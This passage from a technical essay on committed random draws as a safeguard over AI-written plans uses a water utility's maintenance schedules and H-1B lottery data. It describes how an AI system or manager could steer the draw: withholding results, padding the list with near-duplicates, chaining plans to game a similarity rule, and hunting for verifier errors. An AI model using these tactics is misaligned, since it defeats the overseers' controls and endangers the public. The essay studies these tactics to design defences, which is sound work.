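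The method also depends on the League. Members who colluded to learn the seed early could also open every list early, though their knowing the seed would already make the draw fail. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, the documentation for the League's software, members would delete their keys if the League shut down, and nobody could then open the files that were still locked. A capable quantum computer could also break the encryption, though this matters little for a list that opens four days later.

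### Abandoning a draw nobody has seen

In NoCherry, the committer can calculate the result as soon as the beacon value appears, before any relying party sees a receipt. If the regulator hears about draws only from the utility, the manager can discard a bad result, claim that a server didn't respond, and ask to try again under a new name. The excuse is plausible because one in ten of Karamuk and colleagues' trials did not complete at every server, even with the fresher anchors.

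The regulator should therefore ask the servers directly. For the utility's draw, the check would work as follows.

1. After the beacon value appears, the regulator asks every required server for its signed list of commitments under the utility's key.
2. If a server lists the agreed name, the regulator downloads the commitment and checks the utility's signature. It ignores an entry without a signed commitment, so a dishonest server cannot invent a draw and blame the utility.
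3. One signed commitment under the name settles which draw took place. The utility must supply the receipts and the opening for that draw, or it fails.
4. Two different signed commitments under the name also make the draw fail.

The regulator has to do this while the servers still hold the commitments, since they don't keep them forever.

A utility may restart only if every server answers and none has registered the old name. Under this rule, a breakdown at one server can cause an honest utility's draw to fail. At the rate in the trials, that would happen about once every ten years. But a utility that registers on Monday for a value due on Friday has days instead of seconds, which is enough time to confirm that every server has listed its commitment.

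A dishonest server is harder to deal with because the server signs its receipt after the beacon value appears. If it is colluding with the manager, it can see that plan 13 won and then pretend to break down. This gives the manager only the fallback.

### Not carrying out the drawn plan

None of these methods makes the utility follow plan 13 once everyone can read it. The regulator has to compare the plan with work orders and pump records throughout the year. If an AI system sends instructions straight to the pumps, the control system can reject any plan that doesn't match the winning entry in the manifest. The AI system can still do nothing, so the manifest needs a deadline after which the fallback starts without any action from the AI system.

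A deposit can make inaction expensive. In *Riggs*, a set of protocols for sealed-bid auctions, anyone who abandons a bid loses exactly its value. Bidders prove in advance that they have enough money to cover their hidden bids, and the protocols can force the bids open even if every bidder drops out.

The right deposit is harder to calculate for a lottery because there are no bids to show what the result is worth to the committer. If the fallback costs £4.1 million, the manager saves up to £0.3 million by withholding the most expensive plan. A deposit of £0.1 million would still leave ten plans worth withholding, while one above £0.3 million would remove the financial motive. Even the larger deposit would not deter a manager with another reason to prefer the fallback, such as having a friend whose firm did last year's work. A utility with no competitors might also recover a lost deposit from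 its customers. The regulator should hold the deposit until the utility has completed the schedule, and a forfeited deposit should not go to anyone who can cause the draw to fail.

### Choosing a fallback action

The manifest has to describe the fallback in full. If the utility could choose the fallback after the draw, it could withhold plan 13, name plan 7, and get the dangerous schedule every time. A second draw from the same list is also a poor fallback, since it gives the manager another chance at plan 7.

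The fallback needs a more careful review than any plan on the list. A dangerous plan among the 20 has a 5 per cent chance of being drawn, but a committer can ensure that a dangerous fallback is used by always withholding. Last year's schedule should pass this year's verifier, because the network may have changed, and the fire service should read the schedule too. The regulator should keep a copy that other engineers can follow. Doing nothing is rarely safe for a water utility, since pumps that nobody services eventually fail. For an AI system that reroutes water around a burst main, the fallback could be the emergency procedure that human operators already use.

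The committer must also have no reason to prefer it. Let u(a) be the value of plan *a* to the committer, u(f) the value of the fallback, and *D* whatever the committer loses by withholding. Withholding never pays, as long as no retry is possible, if

$$u(f) - D \;\le\; \min_a u(a)$$

Last year's schedule at £4.1 million fails this test without a deposit. The regulator could add precautions to it, such as a spare pump at every stoppage and extra water tankers for the fire service, until it cost £4.5 million. That is £0.1 million more than the most expensive plan, so a manager who wants to save money would carry out whatever plan the draw selected. The precautions would also make the fallback safer. After an honest failure, the fallback would cost £0.3 million more than the average plan, which would average about £30,000 a year if one draw in ten failed.

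A fallback made unattractive to the utility can appeal to somebody else. The fire service, for example, might welcome the extra tankers, so it should not run one of the required servers. This is also a reason to move to the next plan in the random order when the fire service stops a plan.

The test is difficult to apply when the committer is an AI system. The manager's interest in saving money is visible in the utility's accounts, but nobody can reliably list an AI system's preferences, and a higher cost may not matter to it. The operator should therefore write the fallback without the system's help, keep the salts where the system cannot delete them, and make sure people can start the drawn plan themselves.

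## What a correct draw cannot guarantee: who and what is on the list

Suppose the utility follows the whole procedure with its 20 verified plans, and the regulator confirms that plan 13 won. But plan 13 is nearly the same as plan 7. It moves three valve replacements to another month and still stops both pumping stations in the same week. Ten other plans also stop both stations in the same week, because the AI system that wrote the list is biased toward this arrangement.

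Fixing the list before the draw ensures only that a group of *b* plans among *n* is selected with probability *b*/*n*, however the group came to be that large. If 12 of the 20 plans on a list are versions of the one the AI system favours, the draw selects one of them 60 per cent of the time, even if the system has no information about the seed. If all 20 plans share a flaw, the selected plan will have it, and so will the alternates.

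Extra versions of a plan take little effort to write. If the list has 19 other plans, including 19 versions of plan 7 gives a 50 per cent chance that one of them is drawn, and including 171 versions raises the chance to 90 per cent. Officials who check only that no two files are identical would accept either list.

### The quantilizer's missing assumption

The quantilizer's limit on expected harm assumes a base distribution that people trust, such as the schedules that the utility's engineers have used before. Call it D, and let D′ be the distribution of plans on a list that the AI system wrote. Let M be the largest factor by which the list over-represents any plan, so that D′(a) ≤ M·D(a). The limit then becomes

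$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}[c] \;\le\; \frac{M}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]$$

If 5 per cent of the engineers' schedules stop both stations together and 60 per cent of the AI system's plans do, M is at least 12. With M = 12, a draw from the whole list can carry as much expected harm as a quantilizer's draw from the top twelfth of the engineers' schedules. If the engineers would never have written a plan that stops both stations together, D(a) is zero for such a plan, so no value of M is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

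### Omitted and invented plans

Leaving plans out has a similar effect. If three of 20 plans are flawed and the AI system leaves out ten of the sound ones, the chance of drawing a flawed plan rises from 15 to 30 per cent. A reader can't tell from the shorter list that any plans are missing.

NoCherry has the same limit. Karamuk and colleagues note that sampling the committed items shows the quality of those items but cannot show that the data holder left nothing out. They add that election auditors leave this question to a separate compliance audit. A box of ballots missing from a county's manifest cannot be selected, however fair the dice rolls are.

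An election office can at least check the number of ballots against the number of people who voted. Nobody has a similar record of the plans an AI system could have written, so the utility needs other evidence about where its list came from.

Invented entries are easier to catch. Committing to every plan in full rules out empty entries, like the invented record numbers in the visa lottery that Kroll and colleagues discuss. But the utility could still list plans it can't carry out. A schedule that needs 40 crews would pass verification if the specification doesn't mention crews. If eight of the 20 plans are unworkable, and drawing one triggers the fallback action, the utility gets the fallback 40 per cent of the time without withholding anything. Someone should therefore confirm before the freeze that the utility has the staff and equipment for every plan.

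### Duplicate entries in the H-1B lottery

The American H-1B programme shows what can happen when extra entries improve the odds. It lets employers temporarily hire foreign workers for specialised jobs, up to an annual limit of 65,000 new workers plus 20,000 with advanced American degrees. Employers register the people they want to hire, and U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery when demand exceeds the limits. Several employers may register the same person.

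Until 2024, USCIS selected H-1B registrations at random. If each had a one-in-three chance, a person with three registrations would have had about a 70 per cent chance of being selected at least once. USCIS said it had serious concerns that some employers were working together to register the same people. The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the draw so that each person enters once, however many employers register them.

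The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *H-1B Cap Reached for Fiscal Year 2026 and Potential Process Changes Ahead* (2025), gives the figures before and after the change.

| Fiscal year | USCIS drew among | Eligible registrations | Registrations for people with more than one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Registrations | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 | People | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
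| 2026 | People | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

In the first year of the new system, when extra registrations no longer improved a person's odds, registrations for people with more than one fell by about 362,000, while the total fell by about 289,000. So steep a fall suggests that most of the extra registrations had been filed to improve the odds. Some people had genuine offers from several employers, and the rule still allows those registrations.

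The total fell again for fiscal year 2027, to 211,600 registrations, according to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals. This drop is poor evidence about duplicates, since lawyers in Bloomberg Government's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* attribute it mainly to a new $100,000 charge for workers hired from abroad.

The present rule, the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), took effect on 27 February 2026. USCIS still groups all registrations for one person, but now gives that person one to four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with others for the same occupation and area. If employers register one person at different wage levels, USCIS uses the lowest, so an extra registration can reduce a person's chance but never raise it. Each registration also costs the employer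 $215, according to USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4* (2026).

USCIS can match registrations for the same person because each person may use only one passport or travel document. If employers register someone under two identities, USCIS may reject the registrations and any visa petition based on them. Plans have no equivalent identifier, so the utility needs another way to decide when two plans count as the same plan.

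### Why language models may write similar plans

An AI system can fill a list with near-duplicates without trying to influence the draw. Conventional reinforcement learning adjusts a model to maximise its average reward. If 20 kinds of plan all earn the full reward, a model that always writes one kind scores as well as a model that writes all 20, so the training does nothing to preserve variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how models trained this way often settle on a few high-reward responses and suppress others that are equally valid, which researchers call *mode collapse*.

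A verifier would not notice if all 20 candidate plans were versions of the same schedule, and would correctly issue a certificate for each. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that no measure of individual outputs can reveal mode collapse, because each output is good by that measure.

Relying parties therefore need a measure of the whole list. One option is to sort the plans into families, square each family's share of the list, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total. A list with one family of 12 and eight unrelated plans gives

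$$\frac{1}{0.6^2 + 8 \times 0.05^2} = \frac{1}{0.38} \approx 2.6$$

The list is about as varied as a list of 2.6 equally common plans. An AI system could raise this number by adding absurd plans, so the number should not be the only measure. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), which studies models trained with automatically checked answers, recommends reporting correctness, invalid answers and relevant costs alongside the number of distinct kinds of solution.

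Better prompts may make the candidate plans more varied. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) analysed about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The models often repeated themselves on common forms and topics, but their variety approached that of human writers when the request was especially rare or unusual. The paper concludes that models can produce diverse work but tend not to, and advises people who want variety to ask for unique content.

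Adjusting a model's weights can also make its output more varied. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used a word-association test of creative thinking, on which each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 per cent of its output on average. Adjusting the weights reduced that share by 10.2 percentage points. These results suggest that the utility shouldn't assume that 20 outputs from one model are 20 different plans, although poems and word lists are weak evidence about maintenance schedules, which have to satisfy many constraints at once.

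### Merging plans and drawing by group

The utility could merge near-duplicates by a rule fixed before the AI system writes any plans. Suppose each schedule contains 60 pump stoppages, and the rule treats two plans as the same if fewer than six stoppages differ. The 12 versions of plan 7 differ only in their valve work, so they become one entry. With the eight other plans, the list now has nine entries, and the chance of drawing a version of plan 7 drops from 60 to 11.1 per cent.

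The rule also has to specify which version to keep, because the AI system would keep its favourite if it could choose. Merging also discards the other 11 versions, although one might have been useful as an alternate.

Drawing first among groups and then within the winning group avoids both problems. The family still has a 1 in 9 chance, and each version in it has a 1 in 108 chance. The utility can calculate two random numbers from the same seed, using a different label for each. It must fix both the list and the groups before the seed appears.

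Both methods favour unusual plans. If the 12 similar plans are the engineers' standard, sensible schedule and the dangerous plan is one of the other eight, grouping raises the dangerous plan's chance from 5 to 11.1 per cent. The utility would give up some of the protection of following common practice, and that protection is the reason for a quantilizer's base distribution. Grouping makes more sense when one AI system wrote the whole list than when engineers reached the similar plans separately.

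### Gaming the similarity rule

An AI system that knows the rule can write its plans to satisfy it. To make 12 versions of plan 7 count separately, it only has to move six minor stoppages in each version, using different weeks each time, and it can leave the dangerous week unchanged.

The AI system can also make rival plans count as one by adding intermediate plans. Suppose the rule groups A with B and B with C, and therefore treats all three as one group, even though A and C may have little in common. The AI system could link the eight sound plans in a chain like this, so that they share a single entry.

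| What the similarity rule does | Groups | Chance of a version of plan 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Puts all 12 versions in one group | 9 | 11.1% |
| Splits the versions into four groups | 12 | 33.3% |
| Counts every version separately | 20 | 60% |
| Counts every version separately and links the eight sound plans | 13 | 92.3% |

In the last case, the draw is worse than it would be with no similarity rule. Requiring every pair in a group to be similar prevents chains, but there may then be several ways to form the groups, so the rule has to specify which one to use.

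People who commented on the H-1B wage rule expected similar tactics. An employer could classify a job under a lower-paid occupation, where the same salary would count as a higher wage level and get more entries in the draw. One commenter suggested comparing each salary with the highest-paid occupation in a broader category. The Department of Homeland Security declined because this would depart from long-standing guidance and could confuse employers. It relies instead on checking that the later petition matches the registration and on refusing petitions from employers who misdescribed the job.

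The same check wouldn't help the utility much. The AI system can carry out the minor differences exactly as written, because the week a crew paints a valve makes no difference to it. A broader category would be harder to evade, but it would also merge plans that really are different.

Another defence is to hide the similarity rule. Kroll and colleagues observe that the rules for choosing which tax returns to audit may have to stay partly secret so that tax cheats can't exploit them. The regulator could publish a commitment to the similarity rule before the AI system starts work, then reveal the rule once the plans are final but before the seed appears. The commitment prevents the regulator from adapting the rule to the plans. Hiding the rule works best for the first draw. An AI system that sees the rule each year can learn what to expect, so the regulator would have to write a new one.

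### Plans from several sources

The utility could ask four separate planners for plans, perhaps two AI systems from different companies, an engineering firm and its own staff. It would draw a planner first and then one of that planner's plans, so nobody gains by submitting more plans. If *f* of *m* planners want to steer the result, one of them wins the first draw with probability *f*/*m*. A single AI system that submits only versions of plan 7 therefore succeeds at most 25 per cent of the time, provided the other three planners don't list the same arrangement.

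Someone other than the AI system's operator should choose the planners, because an operator could run one model under four names. Commenters on the H-1B rule had a similar worry, that employers might register one worker through subsidiaries and shell companies.

Extra planners cost money, and their plans may be worse. If the AI system's plans cost £4.2 million on average and the other three planners' plans cost £4.5 million, the winning plan will cost about £0.23 million more on average than it did before those planners were added.

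Separate planners help less with honest mistakes. If 5 per cent of each planner's plans are flawed, the draw selects a flawed plan 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the planners make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make the alternates less useful, because the next plan is likely to have the same flaw as the winner. There is some sign that models from different companies overlap in their output. *CreativityNeuro* found "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" among the 30 most common words for all three model families. A more direct cause of overlap for the utility is that every planner works from the same incomplete specification and looks for ways to save money, so several may find that one crew can service both stations in a week.

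### Fixing the generator first

If only one planner is available, the utility can at least stop anyone from hand-picking which of its plans go on the list. Suppose the AI system writes the dangerous arrangement 5 per cent of the time. A manager who has it write 400 plans will get about 20 with that arrangement, enough to fill the list. To prevent this, the utility commits to a process for generating the plans before generating any.

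1. The utility commits to the model, the prompt, the settings, the verifier, and a rule for forming the list, such as taking the first 20 plans that pass. It also names two future beacon values.
2. The first value supplies all the randomness that the model uses to write plans.
3. The model writes plans until 20 have passed, and the utility freezes the list in that order.
4. The second value selects the winner.

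At a rate of 5 per cent, the list now contains one dangerous plan on average, and the chance of 12 or more is less than one in ten billion. The second value has to come after the freeze, because if the first one also selected the winner, anyone who objected to a plan on the draft list could already know whether it had won. The regulator also has to allow only one run of the generator, for the same reason it allows only one draw.

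This method doesn't correct a biased model. If the AI system writes the dangerous arrangement 60 per cent of the time, the list will still contain 12 versions of it on average, and the public record will show that the utility generated them as promised. The utility's manager may also have tested several models and prompts before committing to the combination that favours cheap plans.

Checking the run also takes a lot of work, because the regulator needs access to the model and has to repeat the run exactly. Large models usually run on processors that can add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences may change a word and then everything after it. The utility would need software that prevents this, which may be slower. It also couldn't let engineers improve the plans by hand without losing proof of where they came from.

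### Showing the rejected plans

Publishing the excluded plans would help outsiders judge the listed ones. The excluded plans include those that failed verification and those that the utility dropped after they passed. The verifier should record a hash of every plan as soon as it arrives, because a utility that compiled the record afterwards could leave out any plan it wanted to.

The number of rejected plans is informative even to a regulator who can't see the plans themselves. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one unsafe plan in 1,000. If the AI system submits 4,000 unsafe plans, about four will be approved, and they could make up a fifth of a list of 20. The 20 certificates alone would give a regulator no reason for concern, but nearly 4,000 rejections should lead them to ask whether the AI system was searching for the verifier's mistakes.

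A plan rejected because it cut off a hospital would be useful to a saboteur, so the regulator and the fire service should read the rejected plans in confidence, as they do with the list. They would need help reading thousands of plans. A sound plan that the AI system never wrote will not appear in any record, so the utility's engineers should be able to add plans before the freeze.
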